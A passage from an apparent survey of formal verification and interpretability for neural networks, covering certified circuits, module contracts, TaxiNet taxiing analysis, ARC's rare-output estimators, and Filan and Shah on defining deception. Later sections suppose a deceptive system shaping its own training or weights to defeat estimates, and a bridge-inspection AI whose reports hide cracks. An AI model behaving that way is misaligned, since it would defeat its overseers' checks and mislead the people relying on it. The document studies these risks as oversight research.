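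The explanation leads to a proof because there are standard ways to bound the error when rectangles approximate an area. Where the calculation needs this bound, the slope of the curve is never steeper than 2. An average rectangle is 0.054 radians wide. If its neuron's angle is in the middle, every point in the rectangle is within 0.027 radians of that angle, so the curve differs from the rectangle's height by at most 0.054 there. Adding up these limits gives a bound on the total error. The time needed to compute it grows with the number of neurons plus the number of possible answers, and the computation doesn't require running the MLP on every pair of inputs.

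Yip and colleagues aimed for a relative error below 1, a low bar because estimating every area as zero would give a relative error of exactly 1. The bound covers only the MLP's calculation, so it does not guarantee that the whole model adds correctly. Still, the result shows that researchers can sometimes replace a dense layer of neurons with a formula and prove a limit on the error. Reaching this result took a detailed study of a task whose mathematics people already understood.

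### Circuits that provably match the network

Hadad and colleagues used the verifier α,β-CROWN to find their certified circuits, whose outputs stay within a set tolerance of the full network's throughout a region. For example, suppose that a network computes

ReLU(x) + 3·ReLU(x − 1)

and that someone proposes the first neuron as the circuit, with the second neuron set to zero. At x = 0.9, the second neuron is inactive, so the circuit and the network both give 0.9. At x = 1.1, the network gives 1.4 and the circuit gives 1.1. With a tolerance of 0.1, the circuit passes the test at 0.9 but is not faithful for all inputs between 0.7 and 1.1.

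Hadad and colleagues check a whole region by joining the circuit to a copy of the full network so that both receive the same input. The search starts with the full network and considers each component in turn, removing it only if the verifier can prove that the remaining circuit still matches the full network throughout the region.

They call this robustness to inputs. They also define robustness to patching, where the circuit's input stays fixed while the components outside the circuit take any activations they could have on some input in the region. In the example, x stays at 0.9 and a second copy of the network receives every value z from 0.7 to 1.1. The activation of that copy's second neuron, which can be as high as 0.1, goes into the circuit in place of zero. The output can then reach 1.2 instead of 0.9, so the circuit fails this test too. This test is resampling with a worst-case guarantee,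 because it covers every replacement value from the region instead of a few samples.

The researchers tested the method on four small networks that process images. Three classify handwritten digits (MNIST), traffic signs (GTSRB) and small photographs (CIFAR-10). The fourth, TaxiNet, estimates a control value for a taxiing aircraft from pictures of a runway. The table shows the earlier results on robustness to inputs for each dataset. The certified circuits always held across the region, so the table gives a success rate only for the sampled ones.

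| Dataset | Components searched | Average size of sampled circuits | Average size of certified circuits | Sampled circuits that held across the region | Average time, sampled and certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 34 neurons | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 0.31 s and 612 s |
| GTSRB | 48 filters | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 0.11 s and 991 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 72 filters | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 0.23 s and 2,971 s |
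| TaxiNet | 8 filters | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s and 180 s |

The low figures for the sampled circuits are striking because the regions are tiny. On CIFAR-10, even the largest permitted change to a picture is almost invisible.

However, the sampled method was a weak baseline because it checked each circuit only on the three pictures used to find it. A search that tested many nearby pictures might have found more reliable circuits. The percentages also leave out cases where the verifier ran out of time while checking a sampled circuit, which made up 1% to 5% of the total.

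The results also depend on what counts as a match. For the three classifiers, the main experiments compared only the score of the correct class, and on CIFAR-10 and MNIST the tolerance was 2 points. A circuit could meet this condition and still choose a different class from the network. When Hadad and colleagues instead required an MNIST circuit to keep at least half of the correct class's lead over the runner-up, 73% of the sampled circuits passed. When they limited the change in every class's score to 4 points, only 6% passed.

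Circuits found with ordinary patching also did poorly on the worst-case patching test, with between 33.3% and 63.3% passing, depending on the dataset and on whether the replacement was zero or an average. On MNIST, the certified circuits averaged 17 neurons, compared with 19 or 20 for the ordinary ones. A worst-case test can be easier to pass than zero patching because zero may lie far outside the range of activations that occur in the region. On CIFAR-10, the certified search took about 90 minutes per circuit, and 31% of the checks on ordinary circuits ran out of time.

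### Four kinds of minimal circuit

The full network is always a faithful circuit of itself, so a proof of faithfulness is informative only if the circuit is small. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four meanings of "minimal" and illustrate them with a toy network. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which are each 0 or 1, and six components:

- v₁ = x₂
- v₂ = v₃ = x₁
- v₄ = v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂
- v₆ = x₂ XOR x₂, which is always 0

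The network combines all six with XOR. Two equal values cancel out under XOR, so v₂ cancels v₃, v₄ cancels v₅, and the output is x₂. From weakest to strongest, the four kinds of minimal circuit are:

1. Quasi-minimal: removing at least one of the components breaks the circuit. The full set of six qualifies because the output is wrong without v₁, even though v₆ does nothing.
2. Locally minimal: removing any single component breaks the circuit. An example is {v₁, v₂, v₃}. Removing v₂ alone leaves x₂ XOR x₁, which is wrong, but removing v₂ and v₃ together leaves v₁, which is right.
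3. Subset-minimal: removing any group of components breaks the circuit. The pair {v₂, v₄} computes x₁ XOR (x₁ XOR x₂) = x₂, and neither component works alone.
4. Cardinally minimal: no faithful circuit has fewer components. Here that circuit is {v₁}.

Hadad and colleagues illustrate the first kind with {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅}. But removing any one of the five changes the output, so this set is also locally minimal, and the full set shows the difference more clearly.

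The fast binary search described earlier guarantees only a quasi-minimal circuit, and stronger guarantees require more checks. Trying to remove each of n components once takes n checks, and repeating this until no single component can be removed may take around n².

One pass through the components is enough to find a subset-minimal circuit if adding components never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful. The toy network doesn't have this property, because {v₁} is faithful and {v₁, v₂} isn't. Hadad and colleagues prove that, when a circuit must be robust to inputs and patching at the same time, the property holds under two conditions. The patching region must include the input region, which is easy to arrange. The network must also be able to produce any mixture of activations taken from different inputs in the patching region. This second condition is harder to meet, and fails if, for example,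 two neurons always have equal activations that vary with the input.

For networks with this property, the smallest circuit can also be found without trying every combination. Suppose removing A breaks the network, and so does removing B and C together. Every faithful circuit must then contain A and at least one of B and C. If no other group is critical in this way, the smallest faithful circuits are {A, B} and {A, C}. For the MNIST network, the search covered only critical groups of up to three components, which still took thousands of verifier calls per picture. The groups it found gave a lower limit on the size of the smallest circuit. Some circuits from the simpler search matched that limit, which proves they were as small as possible.

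### What a certified circuit leaves unexplained

The proofs cover much less than the range of inputs a network would receive in use. The guarantee for a typical circuit covers tiny regions around three pictures of the same class, and three other pictures may need a different circuit. The compact proofs cover every possible input, but only for artificial tasks with a short list of tokens.

Enlarging the regions makes the certified circuits larger, so they simplify the network less. For TaxiNet, doubling the permitted change to each pixel increased the average size of a certified circuit from 6.8 to 7.9 of the eight filters. For MNIST, increasing the permitted change fivefold raised the average from 15.8 to 28.8 of the 34 neurons. None of the sampled MNIST circuits held over the larger region.

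The networks are small, and the search divides only part of most of them. The MNIST network has 10,479 weights and biases. In the other three, the components are convolutional filters, so the search leaves the fully connected layers after them whole. On CIFAR-10, these layers contain more than 90% of the network's weights. A circuit of 19 filters therefore still includes most of the original network and leaves far more unexplained than the number of filters suggests.

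The proof shows that certain components are sufficient, but it does not describe what they compute. In the toy network, {v₁} copies x₂, while {v₂, v₄} recovers x₂ from two other values. Both circuits are faithful and subset-minimal, yet they suggest different accounts of how the network works. Méloux and colleagues found the same problem when they counted explanations of small networks.

Hadad and colleagues informally examined what some of their circuits do. For one picture of a bird, the certified circuit contained four first-layer filters, and the sampled circuit contained only three of them. In an altered version of the picture, much of the change was below the bird, where only the fourth filter responded positively. They suggest that this filter may help keep the circuit's output stable, but they haven't tested the idea.

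## Combining modules into a claim about the whole network

Each proof described so far concerns one module or one small network. A claim about a large network would have to combine many such proofs, because no verifier can handle the whole network at once.

### Contracts

The usual way to combine results is through contracts, which state what a module assumes about its inputs and what it then guarantees about its outputs. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes this as a fundamental pattern that many specifications follow. A contract for the car module might be "If both readings lie between 0 and 1, the output is within 0.02 of the larger reading."

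Suppose that a network is a row of n modules, where module k has assumption Aₖ and guarantee Gₖ. To prove something about the whole network, it is enough to check four things:

1. Every input in the network's domain satisfies A₁.
2. Each module meets its own contract, so that Gₖ holds whenever Aₖ does.
3. Each guarantee Gₖ implies the next assumption, Aₖ₊₁.
4. The last guarantee, Gₙ, implies the specification for the whole network.

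*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes the same procedure for systems that combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning. Engineers verify each component locally, then check that its guarantees satisfy the assumptions of the components that depend on it.

Checking modules separately can take much less work than checking the whole network at once. A row of 50 modules with one ReLU neuron each has up to 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) on/off patterns. Checking the modules separately takes at most 100 cases, plus one comparison for each connection. If developers later replace a module, they only need to check that the new one meets the old contract.

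Contracts make the proof easier by letting it ignore everything they leave out, but that can include facts the proof needs. For example, if two modules output x and 1 − x, separate contracts that keep each output between 0 and 1 allow any sum from 0 to 2, as interval bounds would. A joint contract could state that the outputs add up to 1, but someone would first have to notice this.

Engineers often combine modules without contracts. According to *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026), industrial AI systems are typically pipelines of separately designed modules, with no formal guarantee about the behaviour of the whole. Errors then pass from one module to the next.

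### How errors grow along a chain

Suppose that a car has 51 obstacle detectors instead of two, and that its network combines their readings using 50 copies of the module

m(a, b) = 1.02·ReLU(a − b) + 0.99·b

The first copy receives the first two readings as a and b. Every later copy receives the previous copy's output as a and a new reading as b. Each copy's description is max(a, b), so the whole chain should output the largest of the 51 readings. For inputs between 0 and 1, each copy's output is within 0.02 of max(a, b).

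If the first detector reports 1 and all the others report 0, the correct answer is 1. But each copy makes the value 2% larger, so the output is 1.22 after 10 copies and 2.69 after 50.

The contracts fail at the first connection because the second copy receives an input of 1.02, and its contract guarantees the tolerance of 0.02 only for inputs between 0 and 1.

One way to repair the proof is to widen the contracts. The second copy's contract would allow inputs up to 1.02, the third copy's up to 1.0404, and so on. Each copy's output would then fall within the range that the next copy's contract allows. But the tolerance grows with the size of the inputs, so the proof guarantees only that the output of 50 copies is within 1.69 of the right answer. That guarantee is correct but useless, because the readings are between 0 and 1.

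Another option is to change the network by capping every output at 1. The original contracts then fit together, and the chain gives the right answer when the first reading is 1 and the rest are 0. But smaller readings still grow. If the first reading is 0.3 and the rest are 0, the output passes 0.5 after 26 copies, and the car brakes even though no detector reading indicates a likely obstacle.

Errors can also build up while every input stays within the verified domain. Suppose the first reading is 1 and all the others are 0.7. The output falls slightly at each step, from 0.999 after the first copy to 0.915 after the 50th. Each copy satisfies the developers' rule that its output must never fall more than 0.05 below either of its inputs, but the final output is 0.085 below the first reading, so the chain as a whole violates that rule.

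There is a general formula for how much error can build up. Let Eₖ be the largest possible error after k modules and εₖ the tolerance of module k on the inputs it actually receives. Let L be the most by which a module's description can magnify a change in the value it receives from the previous module. Then

Eₖ ≤ L·Eₖ₋₁ + εₖ

For a maximum, L is 1, because changing one input by 0.1 never changes the maximum by more than 0.1. The total error is therefore at most the sum of the tolerances. If L were 2, an error of 0.02 per module could grow to more than 20 after 10 modules. So a proof about a deep network needs to limit both each module's sensitivity and the error in its description.

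### Errors that partly cancel

The formula assumes that every error shifts the output in the same direction. If the errors were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, most of them would cancel, and their typical sum would grow with the square root of the number of modules. The table compares these cases for modules with errors of size 0.02. Its second column gives the error of the car chain when the first reading is 1 and the rest are 0.

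| Number of modules | Error of the car chain | Sum of errors in the same direction | Typical sum of errors with random signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 50 | 1.69 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 6.24 | 2.00 | 0.20 |

If the signs were random, all 50 errors would be positive only about once in 10¹⁵ trials. A worst-case guarantee still has to allow for this case unless someone proves it never happens.

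The errors in the car chain clearly follow a pattern. All the copies have the same weights, so they all overshoot by the same 2% on these inputs. This error is easy to describe, and a researcher who notices it can add it to the module's description. Many small errors with no obvious pattern are harder to deal with.

Gross and colleagues call this problem "compounding structureless errors" and regard it as a key obstacle to compact proofs. It made their guarantee trivial when they simplified the attention matrices one at a time, because they had to assume that the small remainders combined in the most damaging way. Multiplying the matrices out would solve this, but they were trying to avoid that long calculation.

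They speculate that there is often no short explanation, understandable to people, of why such errors don't build up. If so, even good descriptions of every module might not give a useful worst-case guarantee for a deep network. They suggest replacing worst-case assumptions with heuristic guarantees about what typically happens.

### Contracts for a taxiing aircraft

Engineers have used contracts mainly for systems in which a neural network is one component among several. The best-documented example is an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. A camera takes a picture, and a version of the TaxiNet network uses it to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle of its heading. A conventional controller then chooses whether to go straight, turn left or turn right. After the aircraft moves, the cycle repeats.

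This version has 24 layers and takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels as input. To be safe, the aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line and keep its heading within 35 degrees of the line's direction.

In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) replaced the camera and the network with a table of error rates. They divided the possible positions into five zones and the headings into three, then compared TaxiNet's estimates with the truth on 11,108 pictures. TaxiNet recognised a leftward heading 95.7% of the time, a straight heading 67.5% and a rightward heading 51.6%. When the aircraft was in the zone furthest to the left, TaxiNet gave the correct zone for 25% of the pictures and placed the aircraft on the centre line for 38%.

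A program called a probabilistic model checker then combined these error rates with simple models of the controller and the aircraft's movement. It calculated the probability that the aircraft would leave the taxiway or turn too far within a given number of steps. For 30 steps, the calculation took less than 0.1 seconds.

These probabilities are exact for the model, but the error rates are estimates from samples. The analysis assumes that the pictures are representative and that conditions don't change, so it provides no guarantee for weather or lighting missing from the pictures. The researchers tried to account for the limited number of pictures by calculating confidence intervals, but the calculation could not get beyond four steps in two hours.

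They also tested a run-time guard, a set of rules that rejects a picture if TaxiNet's internal activations suggest that its estimate is wrong. After a rejection, the system takes another picture, and it aborts after too many rejections in a row. The guard accepted 82.1% of the pictures. TaxiNet was more accurate on these, which lowered the calculated probability of an accident.

The very small calculated probability of aborting also depends on treating each picture as an independent draw with a 17.9% chance of rejection. Ten rejections in a row would then occur about once in 30 million attempts. In fog, though, ten consecutive pictures would all show the same fog, so the true probability could be far higher.

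Much the same team, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, then took a stricter approach that assumes nothing about the network. They split the system in two, with the controller and the aircraft's movement on one side and the camera and network on the other. They then used this reasoning:

1. If the network's outputs satisfy an assumption A, the aircraft stays safe.
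2. The camera and network always satisfy A.
3. Therefore the aircraft always stays safe.

The method works backwards from the unsafe states to find every sequence of network outputs that could lead to one. The weakest assumption rules out only those sequences.

The weakest assumption can allow many mistakes. Suppose the aircraft starts on the centre line, heading straight, but TaxiNet keeps reporting that it is left of the line and heading right. The controller responds by going straight, which is also the correct command, so the mistake does no harm.

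The assumption can also be much simpler than the system it comes from. With the coarsest division into zones, the model of the controller and aircraft has 99 states and the assumption has seven. With 303 possible network outputs, the model has 92,709 states and the assumption has 301. Generating this larger assumption took 82 seconds.

This analysis proves the first step for the simplified model. Păsăreanu and colleagues say that it is infeasible to prove the second step because the network is too complex and nobody can model the camera and its surroundings precisely.

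Their own error rates suggest the second step would also be false. Suppose the aircraft is in the right-hand zone and heading further right. It must turn left to stay on the taxiway, and only three of the nine possible reports make the controller turn left. If errors in position and heading are independent, as their model assumes, TaxiNet gives one of these three reports only about 74% of the time.

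The researchers therefore use a run-time monitor that stops the system as soon as the network's outputs violate the assumption. A deployed system can't compare these outputs with the aircraft's true position, so the monitor uses a stricter assumption about the outputs alone. A model checker confirmed that the modelled aircraft never left the taxiway or turned too far with this monitor. However, the probability that the monitor will stop the aircraft approaches 1 as the journey gets longer. It rises more slowly for a more accurate network.

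Contracts can give a strong guarantee about a system that contains an unexplained network, but in this case only by shutting the system down when the network makes dangerous mistakes. Shutting down works for an aircraft that can stop safely on the ground, but it is less suitable in the air, or for a language model whose harmful outputs are hard to recognise.

The method partly solves the problem of missing specifications, because it derives what the network must do from a requirement on the whole system. One could try the same inside a network, working backwards from the output to find which activations of a hidden module are acceptable. But the controller has only three commands and works with distances and angles that people understand, while the rest of a language model outside the module is much harder to analyse.

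### Other systems with learned parts

*Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) studies contracts for the vision system of an aircraft that lands itself, and compares them with the weakest assumptions used for TaxiNet. In both cases, the contract states what the vision system must achieve for the whole system to be safe, but someone still has to show that the vision system achieves it.

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) criticises some earlier work, including a method that replaces the vision system with a simpler substitute and measures on samples how closely the two match. This method puts no formal limit on the effect of the vision system's real errors. *Leveraging Compositional Methods for Modeling and Verification of an Autonomous Taxi System* (2023) models a taxiing aircraft with contracts at every level, from general requirements down to low-level control.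 It leaves to future research contracts for components that meet their requirements only imperfectly.

A partial answer is to allow different kinds of evidence in the same argument. *ScenicProver* (2025) can combine contracts supported by proofs with contracts supported only by tests. Under assumptions its developers consider reasonable, it gave a stronger result on two example systems than testing the whole system with the same testing budget. The overall result is probabilistic, and adding methods for analysing neural networks remains future work.

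### Estimates in place of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has described its work as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability with formal verification. It aims to derive a heuristic estimate, rather than a proof, from a network's weights using explicit but unproved assumptions.

The most important of these is the presumption of independence, which means treating two quantities as unrelated unless there is a known reason why they are related. For modules whose errors have unknown signs, this would give a typical total error of 0.14 after 50 modules, compared with a worst case of 1. If the modules turn out to have the same weights, that is a reason to expect related errors, and the estimate must be corrected.

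The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's personal account, uses an example from number theory to show how this differs from sampling. The question is what share of the whole numbers up to 2³⁰ (about one billion) have an even number of prime factors.

Suppose someone checks 1,000 of these numbers and finds that 480 have an even number of prime factors. Sampling gives an estimate of 48%, assuming the other numbers resemble the ones checked. A heuristic estimate might instead start from the assumption that each number independently has a 50% chance. The 1,000 results are then no evidence about the other numbers, so they only move the estimate from 50% to 49.999998%.

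Mathematicians can prove that the share approaches 50% as the range grows. The independence assumption is unproved, although it would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, which is also unproved. If the assumption failed, the estimate could be very wrong. ARC replies that there would then be a reason for the failure, and that adding this reason to the estimator would correct the estimate.

ARC calls such methods mechanistic but says it has no formal definition of the word. Roughly, a mechanistic method never relies on the assumption that unexamined cases resemble examined ones. ARC applies this rule to the parts of a network as well as to the whole.

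### Estimating the probability of rare outputs

Heuristic estimates could be especially useful for rare but catastrophic behaviour. If a system does something catastrophic on one input in a billion, testers who run it on a million random inputs will probably see nothing and estimate the probability as zero, which they could have guessed without testing. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* points out that zero is already very close to the true probability in absolute terms, so it is hard to improve on that guess by sampling.

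The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) shows how knowing a network's structure can help estimate the probability of a rare catastrophe. If a catastrophe requires three independent events, each of which happens on one input in a million, its probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating that probability directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but estimating the three probabilities separately and multiplying them takes only about three million.

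ARC has turned this idea into a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. ARC expects that every network design has a mechanistic estimator that is at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation. The estimator receives the network's weights and an explanation of their structure. The explanation can be about as long as the list of weights, and people may not be able to understand it, because only the estimator has to use it.

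ARC's approach differs greatly from Filan's proposal, in which people read the description and judge it. ARC expects the structures inside neural networks to be far too complex for anyone to understand fully. It wants a complete explanation that an algorithm can use, whereas most interpretability research seeks a partial explanation for people.

In an early version of the principle, the explanation could contain the answer. ARC closed this loophole by requiring the estimator to use the same explanation to answer many randomly chosen questions about the network.

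The principle also covers only the existence of an explanation, which is of little use if nobody can find it. In a stronger version, a second algorithm builds the explanation while the network trains, in time proportional to the training time. If the two took equally long, the total computation would double, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

### Results against sampling

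Before it adopted this principle, ARC tried to estimate the probability of rare outputs in small language models. *Low probability estimation*, a talk by ARC's Jacob Hilton, reports that methods using a model's internal workings did better than naive sampling. Importance sampling, which draws more of the inputs likely to cause the rare output, did better still. The team then moved to simpler networks that it could analyse mathematically.

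In 2025, the Alignment Research Center reported estimators that compete with sampling on several mathematical problems, including estimating the volume of a region bounded by randomly chosen flat surfaces and estimating how often a random logical formula is true.

The main result on neural networks came in May 2026. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues) gives a method for estimating a particular MLP's average output without running the network. The MLP's weights are random, as they are before training, and its inputs follow a normal distribution (the bell curve).

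The average output of a single neuron is simple to calculate. If its input z follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the average of ReLU(z) is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. The next layer takes weighted sums of many such outputs, and the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. Finding the average after the next ReLU also requires knowing how much the sum varies, which depends on how the neurons vary together.

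The method therefore carries a summary of the activations, made up of numbers called cumulants, through the network layer by layer. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order cumulants measure how much each activation varies and how activations vary together. Cumulants of the third order and above measure how far the activations depart from a normal distribution, for which they are all zero. The researchers choose a maximum order, K, and leave out almost everything above it. A higher K makes the estimate more accurate in wide networks but requires much more computation.

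The paper proves that, for a fixed number of layers and sufficiently wide networks, its best method is faster than sampling by a factor of about the network's width. The theorem applies to polynomial activation functions and, for the faster method, requires a sufficiently small error target. It guarantees accuracy on average over random weights, so the estimate for a particular network could be poor.

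The experiments used ReLU networks up to 256 neurons wide. The researchers compared each estimate with the average of about 17 billion samples. For a similar amount of computation, their best methods had about 1,000 times less squared error than sampling in networks with two hidden layers, and about 10 to 100 times less in networks with four. In networks with eight hidden layers, these methods began to do worse than sampling when K reached 4.

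The results for rare outputs are more relevant to safety. In networks with four hidden layers, the researchers estimated the probability that an output would exceed a high threshold. Their method used about as much computation as 5,695 samples. For events with a probability of around one in 570,000, its typical error was less than 30% of the true probability, whereas 5,695 samples would usually not include such an event. The method did better than every alternative they tested until the probability fell to nearly one in 57 million.

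These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The current program spends most of its running time on a small share of them, and the researchers expect to make these operations faster with more work.

The estimates can also guide training, because developers can adjust the weights to lower the estimated loss. Ordinary training does not penalize a rare disaster that never appears in the training examples. Wu and colleagues hope that training on estimates will make such disasters much less likely. So far they have only trained a very small network to imitate a random one, and their method was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, possibly because their guarantees apply to random weights and training makes the weights less random.

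The main limitation of all these results is that they apply to random networks, while the weights of a trained network contain structure that makes it useful and may make it dangerous. Wu and colleagues propose treating the weights as a mixture of a structured part and a random part, but leave this to future work. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), calls the result "an early step". ARC has since launched a contest with the company AIcrowd to improve the estimates for random networks.

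Real inputs are also hard to describe, because nobody has a formula for the distribution of messages that people send to a chatbot. Features of that distribution have to be estimated from examples. ARC's researcher argues that sampling is acceptable here because the inputs come from the outside world, which, unlike the model, has not been shaped by training that might lead it to fool the developers. This argument is weaker where attackers choose the inputs, or where the system's own actions affect its later inputs, which Filan expected of powerful systems.

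### Networks that could defeat the estimate

A worst-case guarantee holds regardless of how the network got its weights, but a heuristic estimate can be badly wrong if the weights contain a relationship the estimator doesn't account for. Suppose a hidden mechanism makes the three rare events in the example always happen together. The true probability is then one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate of 10⁻¹⁸.

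Such a relationship might be accidental or deliberate. Someone who wanted a dangerous network to pass could design its weights so that it looks safe under every simple assumption. In principle, a deceptive system might influence its own training to produce the same result.

It may be impossible to find the hidden relationship by examining the finished weights. According to ARC's researcher, most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so that no efficient method could learn anything from its code beyond its inputs and outputs. If someone scrambled a neural network this way, analysing its weights would be hopeless, and nobody could extract the readable description that Filan's proposal needs.

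ARC responds by proposing to watch the network as it is trained. Scrambling hides how a finished program works, but an observer who sees each piece of structure enter the weights can record it before scrambling hides it. The algorithm that builds the explanation would record this structure throughout training and pass the result to the estimator. Wu and colleagues likewise expect that estimates for trained or adversarially chosen networks will require access to the process that produced the weights.

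Even if this works, it limits who can use the method. A developer could record its own training runs, but a regulator or customer who receives only the finished weights could not. The record would also have to be trustworthy, since a dishonest developer could supply a false one.

The reply also depends on another conjecture, which ARC calls the no-coincidence principle: whenever a network behaves in a way that would be very unlikely according to a simple heuristic estimate, there is a structural reason. ARC does not yet know how to write down such reasons in general. One idea is to use short descriptions of how the weights came about. For example, the game-playing network AlphaZero learned without human games, so the rules of the games, its training algorithm and a random seed would in principle be enough to reproduce its weights. But this would mean repeating the whole training run, so a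 useful explanation would also need longer descriptions that take less time to run.

A researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) admits that ARC doesn't fully understand any non-trivial problem of this kind. He expects that good examples on simple models would be a major advance, and says continued failure to find them would be "a huge red flag". In *Returning to ARC*, the organisation's executive director calls the whole programme "an ambitious bet".

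## Whether verified modules would show that a system is safe

Even if developers had a faithful description of every module in a powerful AI system, and a proof that the descriptions account for the whole network, they would still have to decide whether the system is dangerous. Engineers can define safety for a taxiing aircraft in terms of its distance from the centre line. Filan asked whether a system could cause human extinction and might try to. To answer that, developers would need an equally precise way to recognise a goal, a plan or a deception.

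### Definitions that work before a system runs

Filan divides definitions according to the facts they depend on. Applied to deception, the options might look like this:

- A structural definition depends on facts about the system that are easy to obtain before it runs. For example, a system is deceptive if it can report something that its own internal estimate contradicts.
- A subjective definition depends on an observer's beliefs or preferences. For example, a system is deceptive if people don't trust it.
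- A performance-based definition depends on facts that people can learn only once the system is running. For example, a system is deceptive if its users later discover that it misled them.

Filan wants structural definitions because developers can apply a performance-based definition only when the system may already be causing harm, and a subjective one doesn't refer to anything they can easily measure. He notes that one easy way to make a subjective definition structural is to change "X is frightening if you are scared of it" to "X is frightening if the nearest person, when asked, says so". This gives a definite test, but it doesn't help the person who has to answer. A better way is to work out which facts about a system would justify a rational observer's belief, then use those facts as the definition.

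It is also unclear what counts as running a system. Many interpretability methods run the network on chosen inputs, and patching always does. Filan answered that he cares about whether the outputs can cause a catastrophe, for instance by reaching the internet or a screen that somebody is watching, so running the network in isolation could be acceptable. He assumed that systems have no such access during training and left it to others to determine when a system first gets it.

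To see how far a structural definition of deception might go, imagine an AI system that inspects bridges. One module estimates the probability p that a bridge is unsafe, and another writes a report that gives the probability as r. The developers could require that

|r − p| ≤ 0.05 for every input in the domain

If p is 0.9 and r is 0.1, the system is reporting something it "believes" to be false, which breaks the rule. If both are 0.1 and the bridge then collapses, the system has made an honest mistake, which the rule rightly allows. A verifier could check this rule on a small enough network.

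It may be hard to find p, the system's own estimate, because the network might also contain a number that predicts what a human inspector would say. If human inspectors usually miss a certain kind of crack, this prediction could be 0.1 while p is 0.9. Developers who mistook the prediction for p could prove that the system's report matches the prediction, and approve a system that hides cracks. Tests for locating such numbers are also unreliable when the alignment map is too flexible. Using flexible maps, Sutter and colleagues "found" an algorithm in networks with random weights.

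Even with the right p, the rule covers only one kind of deception. The system could give an accurate figure for the bridge it was asked about and not mention a worse one next to it. For a general-purpose language model, which can mislead people in many ways, no existing definition of deception seems to meet Filan's standard. Narrow rules like the one for bridge reports can meet it if someone has established what the internal numbers mean.

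Dangerous planning is harder to define because the plan may not exist until the system runs. A commenter on Filan's 2020 post gave the example of a chess program that uses minimax, a method that looks ahead at possible moves and replies and picks the move with the best guaranteed result. The algorithm is short enough to understand completely, but the only explanation it would provide for a rook move is that the program had compared some 900,000 moves and countermoves. A human player might explain that she was preparing an attack. Filan thought the human's explanation would be better for finding mistakes at chess, and the algorithm better for finding mistakes in reasoning and predicting behaviour on other boards.

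A proof that a module returns the plan with the highest score shows very little about whether the system is safe. Whether the plan is harmful depends on how the system scores outcomes, what it expects its actions to do, and which situations it encounters. A structural definition of dangerous planning would have to cover all three.

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) heuristic estimates have the same gap. ARC says it still needs "something to align to", a mathematically defined function that scores a model's outputs or the resulting states of the world. It also lists an optional tool, mechanistic anomaly detection, for checking whether outputs look good for the right reasons. In the bridge example, such a tool might flag a reassuring report that didn't come from the usual estimate. Developers wouldn't need a full definition of deception, but they would need to distinguish suspicious causes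 from merely unusual ones.

### Whether developers could afford the check

Filan assumed that developers would check their systems if the check was easy. In the Alignment Newsletter in 2020, Rohin Shah doubted that checking would be easy. He agreed that analysing networks was useful, but called mechanistic transparency "far too strong a property for us to aim for" and expected it to cost far more than training the network.

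In the discussion under Filan's post, Shah compared the task to understanding a laptop. He said he didn't understand laptops mechanistically despite a lot of training in computer science, even though people had designed them to be understandable and written good teaching materials about them. Filan replied that only a system's developers have to understand it, and that no single person has to understand all of it. Some people could study the lowest-level parts while others worked with reliable summaries of them. Shah then withdrew the example, because he had only meant that the task was hard.

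Another commenter pointed out that engineers came to understand laptops by developing them gradually. Shah agreed that developers could do the same with neural networks if they built and understood one module at a time, but he expected the results to be less competitive than a network trained all at once. Understanding a network after training would be more like studying a laptop that had fallen from the sky. As a compromise, he suggested that developers train a moderately capable network, study its modules and reuse them in a more capable one.

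They disagreed mainly about how the cost would grow. Shah thought it would grow in proportion to the size of the network at best, and probably faster. He guessed that even with proportional growth, an understood system might cost 100 times as much as an opaque one. When Filan questioned this figure, Shah said he had made it up and that an estimate based on existing research would be much higher. Training an image classifier cost about $50, while researchers had spent perhaps ten person-years trying to understand one. At $250,000 per person-year, that is $2.5 million, or 50,000 times the training cost. Shah listed corrections that would lower the ratio, such as including the cost of collecting data, and Filan expected later efforts to be cheaper because researchers had learned what to look for.

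Filan also argued that training costs grow faster than network size. He used a published scaling law in which the loss falls in proportion to C^−0.05 when computation C is the limit, and to N^−0.08 when the number of parameters N is the limit. Setting these equal gives

C ∝ N^1.6

He warned that this step might not be valid, but Shah found the resulting estimate reasonable. The estimate greatly affects the argument. Suppose understanding a network costs 100 times as much as training it, and the network then becomes 1,000 times larger, so that training costs about 63,000 times as much as before.

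| Cost of understanding grows in proportion to | Increase in the cost of understanding | New cost of understanding, compared with training |
|---|---|---|
| N | 1,000 times | 1.6 times |
| N^1.6 | 63,000 times | 100 times |
| N² | 1,000,000 times | 1,600 times |

Nobody has measured which row is closest to the truth. Shah still doubted that understanding would come to take relatively less effort, partly because more capable systems may use concepts that people don't have. A commenter quoted the researcher Wei Dai, who expected a human-level system trained only for capability to look like "spaghetti code written by a superintelligence". Filan conceded that unfamiliar concepts would make the work harder. He was more hopeful about planning, which he thought was more likely than image recognition to use crisp algorithms. He was also more hopeful about training networks to be simpler.

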